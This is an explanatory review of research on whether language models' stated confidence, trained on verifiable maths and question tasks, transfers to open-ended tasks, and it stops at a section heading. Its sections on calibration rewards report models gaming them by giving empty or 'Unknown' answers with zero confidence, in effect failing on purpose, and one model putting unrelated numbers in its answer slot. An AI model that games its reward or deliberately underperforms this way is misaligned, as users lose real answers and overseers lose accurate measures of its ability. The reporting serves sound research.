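# Transfer of confidence calibration from verifiable tasks to open-ended tasks

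## What calibration is, and what makes a task open-ended

Confidence calibration is the agreement between how sure a forecaster claims to be and how often the forecaster is right. For example, a meteorologist is well calibrated at the 70% level if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can also state a probability next to an answer when asked. Researchers call this probability verbalized confidence.

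Training can also make a language model's stated confidence more accurate, as long as something can check its answers. Tasks in mathematics, programming and factual quizzes are verifiable because an answer key or a set of software tests can check the results. Much of what people want from a language model, such as essays, research reports and advice, is open-ended, meaning that it has no single checkable answer. The question of calibration transfer is whether training a model on verifiable tasks also makes its stated confidence more accurate on open-ended ones.

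Suppose a model solves an equation, writes a function that sorts customer records, and advises a nurse on whether to retrain as a teacher, adding "80% confident" to each answer. For the equation, the 80% can only be the probability that the answer is correct. For the function, it could be, for example, the probability that the code passes its tests or that the programmer in charge would accept it. For the advice, it could be the probability that the nurse is glad of it in five years, the probability that a careers adviser would approve, or a rating of eight out of ten, and the nurse can't tell which from the number alone.

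### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, of the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) restates this standard definition for language models. Calibration is a property of a whole batch of answers, and measuring it requires a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether that answer was right.

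Suppose a model gives ten answers, states 80% confidence for each, and gets six right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Each right answer contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one 0.8² = 0.64, so the score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. If the model had stated 60% for each answer, it would have scored (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

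No other single number would have beaten 60%. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero when q equals p. A scoring rule is proper if its expected score is best when the forecaster states the true probability. Some natural-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and the outcome, a model with a 60% chance of being right would minimize its expected penalty by claiming 100%.

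Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. It groups answers by similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A perfect score is 0. The model that reported 80% confidence and got 60% right has an ECE of 0.20, and the one that reported 60% has an ECE of 0.

A forecaster can reach an ECE near zero by always giving the base rate, which is the share of answers a model gets right on a set of tasks. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using programming exercises, about 72% of which GPT-3.5 solved. A forecaster who says "72%" every time gets an ECE of about zero and a Brier score of 0.72 × 0.28 ≈ 0.20 without looking at any of the programs, but cannot tell a user which ones to distrust.

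AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The table compares four ways of assigning confidence to ten answers, six of which are right.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
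|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 60% on every answer | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 95% and 75% on the same two groups | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

The model in the bottom row ranks its answers just as well as the model above it, but its confidences can't be used as probabilities. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so inflating them all without changing their order leaves it the same. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai et al., 2023) uses "absolute confidence" for confidence that matches the success rate and "relative confidence" for confidence that ranks right answers above wrong ones. It also notes that ECE depends on how answers are grouped, because overconfidence on some answers and underconfidence on others can cancel out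 within a group.

### Why rewarding only correctness breeds overconfidence

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program scores the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored 1. A lucky guess therefore scores the same as a known answer. A model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average by giving it and 0 by writing "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. They also found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade this way. If a wrong answer instead loses 9 points and a right one gains 1, answering beats abstaining only when the model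 is more than 90% confident.

The proof concerns guessing, and extending it to the confidence a model states with its guess takes a further step. The reward does not depend on that number, so training does not correct it when it is too high, and its effect on stated confidence has to be found by experiment. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model (7 billion parameters) with RLVR on questions about sets of documents and tested it on six other question sets. Average ECE on those sets rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after. Accuracy after training was 53.9%, so a model that claimed certainty on every answer would also have had an ECE of 0.46. The AUROC of 0.50 is consistent with such constant certainty too. Damani and colleagues then tried adding a Brier term to the reward, which makes the reward depend on the stated confidence as well.

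Correctness-only rewards cannot fully explain poor calibration. GPT-4 was close to calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning based on human preferences and clearly less so afterwards, according to OpenAI charts reprinted by Kalai and colleagues. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 popular models and found that they were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in developers' reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

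### What event the number refers to

Each of these measures needs a definite event that either happens or does not, and defining that event takes several choices. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and large models on command-line tasks, gives the model only the task instruction and asks for its chance of success as a number between 0 and 1. It averages five such numbers, lets the model attempt the task several times, and counts runs that end in an error as failures. An estimate of 80% therefore means that 80% of this model's attempts at this task will succeed. If the model gave the number after finishing, it would instead be the chance that this particular attempt is right.

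Even for code, two reasonable definitions of correctness can give different results. Spiess and colleagues scored programs both by exact match with a known solution and by whether they pass the tests, and a program can easily fail the match and pass every test. They also looked at the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words as it generates them, which are a different signal from verbalized confidence. Among thousands of code completions, those with an average probability above 90% passed their tests only 52% of the time. A high average probability means that the text is a likely continuation, whereas a programmer cares whether the code works.

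Passing automated tests may not be the same event as writing a code change that a project would accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes that AI agents had written for real bug reports. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. If that rate were the same at every confidence level, a model whose 80% confidence was calibrated for passing the tests would be right only about 40% of the time about a maintainer accepting the change. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so the gap may be smaller now, but the two events remain distinct. Tests can also reject working fixes, because programmers often write them to validate one specific fix, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out. METR found this problem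 in only one of the 27 issues it checked.

Long answers are harder to calibrate because they can be partly right. In *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe that this makes a single confidence figure ambiguous. A stated 80% can mean an 80% chance that the whole answer is right, or certainty that 80% of it is. For example, a report that has an 80% chance of being flawless and is otherwise worthless will pass four times in five, whether the pass mark is 70% or 90%. A report that is certain to get 80% of its points right will always pass at 70% and never at 90%. Huang and colleagues propose that the model instead state a probability for each degree of correctness.

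Most researchers instead reduce long answers to two classes. *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual methods, which include setting a threshold on a partial-credit score, searching the text for an expected phrase, and splitting the text into small claims. Each method makes it possible to compute ECE and the Brier score, but the results depend on choices the researcher makes. For example, raising the threshold can lower the success rate and make a model that looked well calibrated look overconfident, even though its answers are the same.

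### A ladder of tasks

Tasks can be ordered from the most to the least definite standard for judging an answer: short-answer questions with a key, long texts whose claims can be checked separately, forecasts that can be checked against later events, tasks whose answers only a judge can grade, and questions with no agreed standard.

A short answer counts as right if it matches the answer key, and code does if it passes its tests. A program can check either one immediately and with little compute, so these tasks are the natural place to train calibration.

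A long factual text can be judged right or wrong claim by claim or as a whole. In *LoVeC* (2025), the model scores each sentence from 0 to 10 for how certain it is that the sentence is factually correct. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a whole biography as an error if it contains even one falsehood, though they add that degrees of error would be more natural. Their rule is much stricter than judging each claim separately. If a biography makes 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 36%. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead calls a text calibrated if its readers can use it to make calibrated predictions about related questions. A text can also consist entirely of true sentences and still miss the point of the question, which checking claims one by one would not detect.

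Forecasts rank as more open-ended than short answers because nobody knows the outcome when the model answers, and a training run cannot wait months for it. One could still fairly place the two together, since a forecast is right if the event happens, which is as objective as an answer key. The probability in a forecast is also the answer itself, so there is no separate confidence to state.

When only a judge can grade an answer, "right" means that the judge's score passes some threshold, and the stated confidence becomes a prediction of whether it will. The judge is usually another language model. Hsu and colleagues collect evidence that such judges favour text like their own, are influenced by the order in which answers appear, and misrank answers to problems they cannot solve themselves. Human experts are noisy too. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes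 that the projects had already adopted. In an early experiment on confidence in open-ended answers, *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) trained small models to estimate their confidence on questions with answer keys, where ECE was between 5% and 25%. On 300 open questions from real chats, scored by GPT-4, ECE for a model trained the same way was about 66%. The training used no GPT-4 scores, so the high ECE could reflect poor self-assessment or a different use of the scale.

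Questions with no agreed standard, such as "How to stay healthy?", may have no right answer to be calibrated to. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with sentence pairs that 100 people each sorted into three categories. The paper imagines an oracle that predicts the vote shares exactly, so if 60 people choose a category, the oracle gives it 60%. Scoring counts the majority's choice as the right answer, so the oracle is right every time but looks badly underconfident. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary classifier that got 74% of the items right. The pairs were chosen for disagreement, so the effect is stronger there than elsewhere. Baan and colleagues conclude that models should predict the spread of human opinion in such cases. Career advice is harder still, because it has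 no fixed set of categories for people to vote on.

### What would count as transfer

Researchers call a test in-domain if it uses the kind of task the model trained on, and out-of-domain if it uses another kind. An out-of-domain test is often no more open-ended than the training task. Damani and colleagues tested their document-trained model on six other question sets, covering trivia, obscure facts, school and competition mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science, and all six have answer keys. Tasks described as "open-ended" can also have right and wrong answers. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses the term for questions that a model answers in free text. The framework samples several answers, groups them by meaning and takes the frequency of each group as the confidence, but computing ECE from those frequencies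 still requires judging each answer right or wrong.

Transfer to open-ended tasks in the stricter sense would show up as lower ECE together with higher AUROC, on tasks higher up the ladder than those used in training, with no loss in answer quality. Both measures are needed because a model could lower its ECE just by learning a better average confidence, or raise its AUROC while its stated confidences remained inflated. Answer quality matters because a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has a perfect Brier score and a perfect ECE. In long text, a model is more likely to improve its scores by writing only short, safe sentences. The comparison should also be with the same model before any such training. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, RLVR raised out-of-domain ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, so a method that only reversed this increase would look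 like progress against the RLVR-trained model but would show no improvement over the original.

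## Training on maths and document questions, testing on other questions

Damani and colleagues at MIT added a Brier term to RLVR and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They trained one copy of a model on document questions and another on maths, then tested each on kinds of question it had not been trained on.

### Paying for the answer and the confidence together

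Under RLCR, an answer earns 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and that same 1 or 0. A right answer with confidence q therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so a model that states its true chance of being right gets p² on average. If that chance is 60%, the model averages 0.36 by stating 60% and 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 by stating 100%. Under RLVR, it would average 0.6 either way.

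The same formula also favours the answer most likely to be right, because p² grows with p. For a model that reports its confidence honestly, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 40% chance has 0.16. Damani and colleagues prove both properties, so in theory the calibration term doesn't reduce accuracy. The proof describes the best behaviour on questions that the reward scores, and doesn't cover what a model does with other kinds of question after training.

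### How a calibration reward can pay for deliberate failure

RLCR has to reward correct answers as well as calibration, because a model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained with RLVR and trained it further on the Brier penalty alone. It learned to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

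Adding a point for correctness does not always solve the problem, because some scoring rules penalize accurately reported uncertainty more heavily than the Brier score does. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, gives ln(q) for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its penalty has no limit. A wrong answer loses 4.6 points at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%. A model that accurately reports a 60% chance of being right loses an average of 0.67 points from the log score, which is more than the 0.6 it gains on average from the correctness point.

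The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under four reward functions. Failing on purpose and stating 0% confidence gets a reward of 0 under all four, so it scores higher than an honest attempt wherever the entry is negative.

| Reward | 30% chance of being right | 60% chance | 90% chance | An honest attempt pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 | never |
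| 1 point and the log score | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 | 65% |
| 1 point and twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 50% |
| 1 point and the Brier penalty (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0% |

A larger bonus for right answers lowers the break-even point for the log score but never brings it to zero. Damani and colleagues give the general condition that, at confidence p, the score's penalty for a right answer may exceed its penalty for a wrong one by at most the size of the bonus. That difference is 1 − 2p for the Brier score, so it never goes above 1, but for the log score it grows without limit as p approaches 0.

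Damani and colleagues first showed the problem in a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could instead give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. Under the log version of the reward, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. With the Brier version it kept guessing, got 34% right and had an ECE of 0.02. On document questions, however, the log version did little harm, with accuracy of 59.5% against 62.1% for RLCR.

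Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found deliberate failure on ordinary question sets. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on questions about documents with some paragraphs removed. With a correctness-only reward, it got 63% of the easy questions and 21% of the hard ones right. With a reward that added the log score to a point for correctness, it got 20% and 2%. On one set of difficult maths problems, accuracy fell to about zero under both the log score and the doubled Brier penalty. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. Under the RLCR reward, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of correctness-only training on every set. Accuracy also held up when Tan and colleagues shrank the log score to about a fifth of its size.

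Deliberate failure can be hard to notice because it often affects only some questions. A model that gives up on hard questions may still raise its overall accuracy if it is learning easy ones at the same time.

### The two training runs

Both runs started from the base version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The document run used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. Damani and colleagues included both of the needed paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest. The model could therefore answer many questions only from memory or by guessing, which gave it an incentive to report low confidence.

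For the maths run, the researchers used 15,000 problems with numerical answers from the Big-Math collection, leaving out those that another open model solved more than 70% of the time. In both runs, the RLCR model wrote out its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The RLVR model was not trained to state its confidence, so at test time the researchers added a sentence to its output asking for the number.

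The table shows the main results. The out-of-domain figures are averages over six question sets for the document run and five for the maths run.

| Model | ECE in-domain | ECE out-of-domain | AUROC out-of-domain | Accuracy out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document run: before training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 53.3% |
| Document run: RLVR | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 53.9% |
| Document run: RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 56.2% |
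| Maths run: before training | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 47.8% |
| Maths run: RLVR | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 52.5% |
| Maths run: RLCR | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 50.9% |

RLCR improved calibration on types of question not used in training. Compared with the model before training, out-of-domain ECE fell by nearly half in both runs, AUROC rose, and accuracy rose slightly. The gain is therefore more than a recovery from the damage done by RLVR. Calibration was still much worse out of domain than in domain, especially in the document run, where ECE was seven times as high.

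In *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, Isha Puri, a lead author, told MIT EECS that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration. The figures support this only for unfamiliar questions. On familiar ones, RLVR lowered ECE in both runs, from 0.53 to 0.37 and from 0.39 to 0.26. The RLVR model gave near-certain confidence almost everywhere, so its ECE on familiar questions fell as it made fewer errors. The harm also depends on the model. When Damani and colleagues repeated the document run with the newer Qwen3-8B, RLVR left out-of-domain ECE almost unchanged (0.28 before, 0.29 after), while RLCR lowered it to 0.17. With OLMo-2-7B, an open model from a different developer, RLCR lowered it from 0.48 to 0.20.

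### Results on the separate test sets

Results differ widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. The next table lists the sets for the document run, from hardest to easiest for the trained model.

| Test set | Accuracy after RLCR | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
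| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45% | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91% | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Calibration got much worse on CommonsenseQA. The trained model got 91% of these questions right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of its ECE of 0.30, and most of the error must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA, where it got only 12% right, most of the error must be overconfidence by the same reasoning. ECE was lowest on TriviaQA, where accuracy was close to the 62% the model reached on HotpotQA. We would expect this if the model had partly learned an average level of confidence that suited its training questions.

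The model learned more than a shift in its average confidence, because such a shift leaves AUROC unchanged and AUROC rose on all six sets. After training only on document questions, the model became better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones even on maths problems. But its AUROC on GPQA was 0.55, hardly better than chance, so the low ECE there is little evidence that a user could rely on its confidence for a particular science question.

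The maths run shows the same pattern. ECE after training was 0.10 on both TriviaQA and GPQA, 0.34 on CommonsenseQA and 0.54 on SimpleQA.

Damani and colleagues also tried a variant of the maths run with a supervised warm-up. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had written the analysis of uncertainty. This gave the best out-of-domain ECE of any maths-trained model, 0.18, but accuracy dropped to 43.8%, against 52.5% for RLVR. They found from the outputs that the model often worked out the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the space for the answer. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, but ECE rose to 0.21 and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62, close to the 0.60 of plain RLCR. Some of the variant's apparent advantage may have come from the misplaced numbers,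 since the model could easily give low confidence to a random number offered as the answer to a trivia question.

### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) appeared in March 2025, a few months before RLCR. Its method rewards the model with the log score and gives no added point for a right answer. That reward would strongly favour deliberately wrong answers if it could influence them. The method therefore has the model answer first and then treats the answer as fixed, so that training changes only how the model produces the confidence that follows, a whole number from 0 to 10. It also caps the penalty by treating any confidence below 0.1% or above 99.9% as if it were at that limit.

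Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, was trained on TriviaQA. On that set, its ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. The model was then tested on multiple-choice questions from medical exams (MedQA) and on CommonsenseQA.

| Test set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
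| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The medical result is a large improvement on a subject the model had not trained on. On CommonsenseQA, ECE did not improve, although the model ranked its answers better. RLCR had the same mixed result on that set, with a different starting model, scoring rule and training questions. Improvements in ECE seem to transfer less well than improvements in ranking, at least on this set.

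Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested a less familiar format, using questions from the QAMPARI dataset that have many correct answers. The model has to list the answers and give a confidence for each. A model trained to give a single answer had an ECE of 0.18 when listing several, compared with 0.53 without any confidence training and 0.11 for a model trained on lists. Lists are a small step towards longer answers, but a program could still check each item against a key.

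### Independent reruns

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, used both methods to train Qwen3-8B on maths problems, then tested it on eight sets of general questions, mostly factual. Average ECE was 0.47 before training and 0.52 after RLVR. RLCR lowered it to 0.31 and Rewarding Doubt to 0.24. AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69 with RLCR and to 0.70 with Rewarding Doubt, and accuracy fell by less than two points. A separate group has therefore also found an improvement, but it is smaller than in the original experiments, and an ECE of 0.31 still means a large average gap, 31 percentage points, between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

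Wang and colleagues trace much of the remaining error to the confidences a model gives before this training starts. Qwen3-8B and two other models gave a confidence below 50% on fewer than 5% of maths answers, including wrong ones, and their confidences clustered on a few high values. Reinforcement learning can only reward or penalize numbers the model writes, so a model that almost never writes "30%" rarely gets the chance to learn that 30% would have earned a higher reward. They prove that training pushes the model towards or away from each value in proportion to how often the model already uses it. A model that gives the same high number 99% of the time therefore gets only a very weak push to change.

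After RLCR, the model's confidence still clustered around a few values. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that RLCR models use the same few values for right and wrong answers, and proposes reading confidence from the model's output probabilities instead of from a number it writes. But Damani and colleagues found that their RLCR model used the full range from 0 to 1, even on unfamiliar questions. This might be because a third of their training questions came with none of the evidence needed to answer them.

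As a remedy, Wang and colleagues added a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. The model answered each question 50 times, and each answer got a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). They then trained on equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the model got used to writing low numbers as well as high ones. Adding this stage lowered RLCR's out-of-domain ECE from 0.31 to 0.18 and raised its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.71. The supervised stage alone lowered ECE to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. It made the model less confident in general and worse at picking out its mistakes on unfamiliar questions.

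### Possible reasons for the transfer

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with a separate classifier, a second model of the same size that they trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. In the document run, the classifier was almost as well calibrated as RLCR on familiar questions (ECE 0.07 against 0.03). On unfamiliar ones, its ECE was 0.24 and its AUROC 0.58, against 0.21 and 0.68 for RLCR. They suggest three possible reasons why RLCR transfers better: the model reasons in writing about its uncertainty, its confidence has to keep up with its improving accuracy during training, and it can judge an answer using the same internal representations that produced it.

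They tested the effect of the written reasoning by telling the trained models to leave it out, or to add it.

| Model in the document run | ECE in-domain | ECE out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR with written analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR without it | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLVR with written analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLVR without it | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The written analysis helps both models, but the reward makes a much bigger difference. The RLCR model tested without the analysis had still practised writing it throughout training, so the result does not show how well a model would do if it had never written one. Damani and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict correctness from the RLCR model's output with the stated confidence removed. Small classifiers did better when trained on this output than on plain RLVR output. At 7 billion parameters the two did about equally well, which suggests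 that a capable enough classifier can find the same warning signs in the solution itself.

The evidence is mixed on whether confidence transfers better when it is trained while the answers are still changing. Damani and colleagues kept the answers fixed by starting from the finished RLVR model and training only the analysis and the confidence, with a Brier reward. This version had an out-of-domain ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.57, clearly worse than RLCR, though they note that the RLVR model may have been a poor starting point. In the reruns by Wang and colleagues, Rewarding Doubt also started from a finished RLVR model and trained only the confidence, yet it had a lower out-of-domain ECE than RLCR and about the same AUROC. There is some support for training confidence alongside changing answers in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), which trains a separate "companion" to judge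 a model's answers at successive stages of that model's training, and tests whether confidence learned on maths carries over to factual questions. The companion had a growing advantage over a comparison method, PostCal, and *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* suggests that training on more stages may be the reason.

Access to the model's internal representations is not enough for calibration to transfer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that reads those representations and predicts whether the answer is right. It matched Rewarding Doubt on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.02, but did worse on CommonsenseQA (0.48 against 0.29) and MedQA (0.21 against 0.11). In Damani and colleagues' experiment with document questions, a simpler probe also did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar questions (ECE 0.38). If shared representations do help, it is probably because training can change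 them, which a probe can't do.

### Confidence in rival answers

Damani and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidences are consistent with one another. They had it answer the same question several times, averaged its confidence in each distinct answer and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should be at most 100%. For example, a model might say an actor was French with 70% confidence and, on another attempt, Italian with 60%. These add up to 130%, so it must be overconfident about at least one answer.

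The RLCR model's total confidence across rival answers was close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar question sets the total was above 1, but much closer to 1 than the RLVR model's. The RLCR model had learned to divide its confidence sensibly among rival answers to the kind of question it trained on, but had only partly learned to do so for other kinds.

The check on rival answers needs no answer key, unlike the ECE and AUROC figures. For trivia and some other datasets, Damani and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers, but it only had to compare a short answer with the correct one. The results show partial transfer from one subject to another, and from supplied documents to facts a model has to remember, but they don't show transfer to open-ended work. RLCR's reward also requires every training answer to be marked right or wrong. For an essay or a piece of advice, a judge model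 would have to do the marking, as in later adaptations of the method. The check on rival answers would not work for essays either, because two different essays on the same question can both be good.

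## From competition maths to obscure facts

The maths-trained RLCR model was worst calibrated on SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short questions about obscure facts. A model can check its own working on a maths problem, but whether it can recall the year a minor painter died depends mostly on its training text. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used SimpleQA as their main test of transfer from maths. They trained a small open model (Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 4 billion parameters) on about 17,000 maths problems, then tested it on SimpleQA with no further training.

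### Averaging the reward over all levels of risk

Some users want a best guess, and others would rather have no answer than a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues had proposed stating this preference in the prompt, as a confidence threshold t and a matching penalty for wrong answers. The penalty is t/(1 − t) points when a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Wu and colleagues first trained a model on this scheme, with a random threshold in each prompt. The model refused at about the same rate whatever the threshold was. It also refused too often at a threshold of 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

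They then took the threshold out of the prompt. In the new version, the model gives an answer with a confidence q, and a fixed rule shows the answer only to users whose threshold is no higher than q. Wu and colleagues also rescaled the points. A right answer that the user sees earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and a withheld answer earns 2t − 1, so showing an answer still pays only when its chance of being right is above t. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, withheld answers contribute q − q² to the average. The average rewards are therefore

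right answer: q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²

wrong answer: −q + (q − q²) = −q².

Since 2q − q² equals 1 − (1 − q)², this is the RLCR reward. Here the balance between correctness and calibration follows from an assumption about users, so nobody has to choose the size of the bonus for a right answer.

The reward changes if most users are assumed to want either any guess at all or near-certainty. The average then becomes a form of the log score with limits on how low or high the confidence can go. The log score had led other models to fail on purpose, but this version removes the incentive to do so. A deliberately wrong answer with the lowest allowed confidence earns 0, and an honest attempt earns at least 0 on average. On hard maths problems, the model trained this way got 36.4% right, compared with 36.1% for one that Wu and colleagues trained on correctness alone.

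### Good calibration on maths

The main maths test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in the AIME, an American invitational competition. Wu and colleagues measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE, which avoids sorting answers into groups. The table shows their results on BeyondAIME and SimpleQA. The critic in the last row is a second network, explained below.

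| Source of confidence | Maths: calibration error | Maths: AUROC | Maths: accuracy | SimpleQA: calibration error | SimpleQA: AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.63 | 0.72 | 29.1% | 0.82 | 0.56 | 6.2% |
| Stated, after training with the averaged reward | 0.18 | 0.90 | 39.5% | 0.46 | 0.70 | 5.8% |
| Read from the critic | 0.06 | 0.88 | 38.7% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 3.1% |

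After training, the small model was much better than GPT-5 at telling its right maths answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.90 against 0.71), although GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems. Their calibration errors were similar, at 0.18 and 0.16. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5, which only got a prompt asking for its confidence. The 2024 and 2025 AIME better suit the small model's ability, and its calibration error on them was only 0.03 and 0.08.

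### What an error of 0.46 means on SimpleQA

On SimpleQA, calibration error fell by almost half and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, so some of what the model learned on maths carried over. But the model was still far too confident, with an accuracy of about 6% and a calibration error of 0.46. Calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the model's average confidence was at most about 52%, and equal to that if it was overconfident at every confidence level. By the same calculation, its average confidence before training was at most 88%.

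The Brier score fell from 0.76 to 0.34, but assigning 6% confidence to every answer would have scored about 0.05.

Ignoring every answer below 50% confidence would not have protected a user either. Wu and colleagues report that this cut-off made the right decision, letting through a right answer or holding back a wrong one, on 54% of SimpleQA questions. The model answered no more than 6% of the questions correctly, so held-back right answers account for at most 6 points of the remaining 46%. The model therefore gave a wrong answer with at least 50% confidence on at least 40% of all the questions. At most 11% of the answers that passed the cut-off were right. Holding back every answer would have been the right decision 94% of the time.

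Wu and colleagues conclude that they trained a transferable "meta-skill", and that calibration can be learned independently of factual knowledge. The best evidence for this is AUROC, which does not depend directly on accuracy. The small model scored 0.70, above Grok-4 (0.66) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.56), although both know far more facts. The calibration errors are weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues describe the small model's error as on par with those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Grok-4's was clearly lower, at 0.31. Matching Gemini 2.5 Pro's error of 0.45 shows little, because that is what we would expect from a model that claims near-certainty on everything and gets 55% right.

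On maths, training on correctness alone lowered calibration error from 0.63 to 0.56 and raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.79. Wu and colleagues give no SimpleQA figures for that model's stated confidence, so some of the SimpleQA gain may come from extra maths training rather than the calibration reward.

### The critic: best on maths, poor on facts

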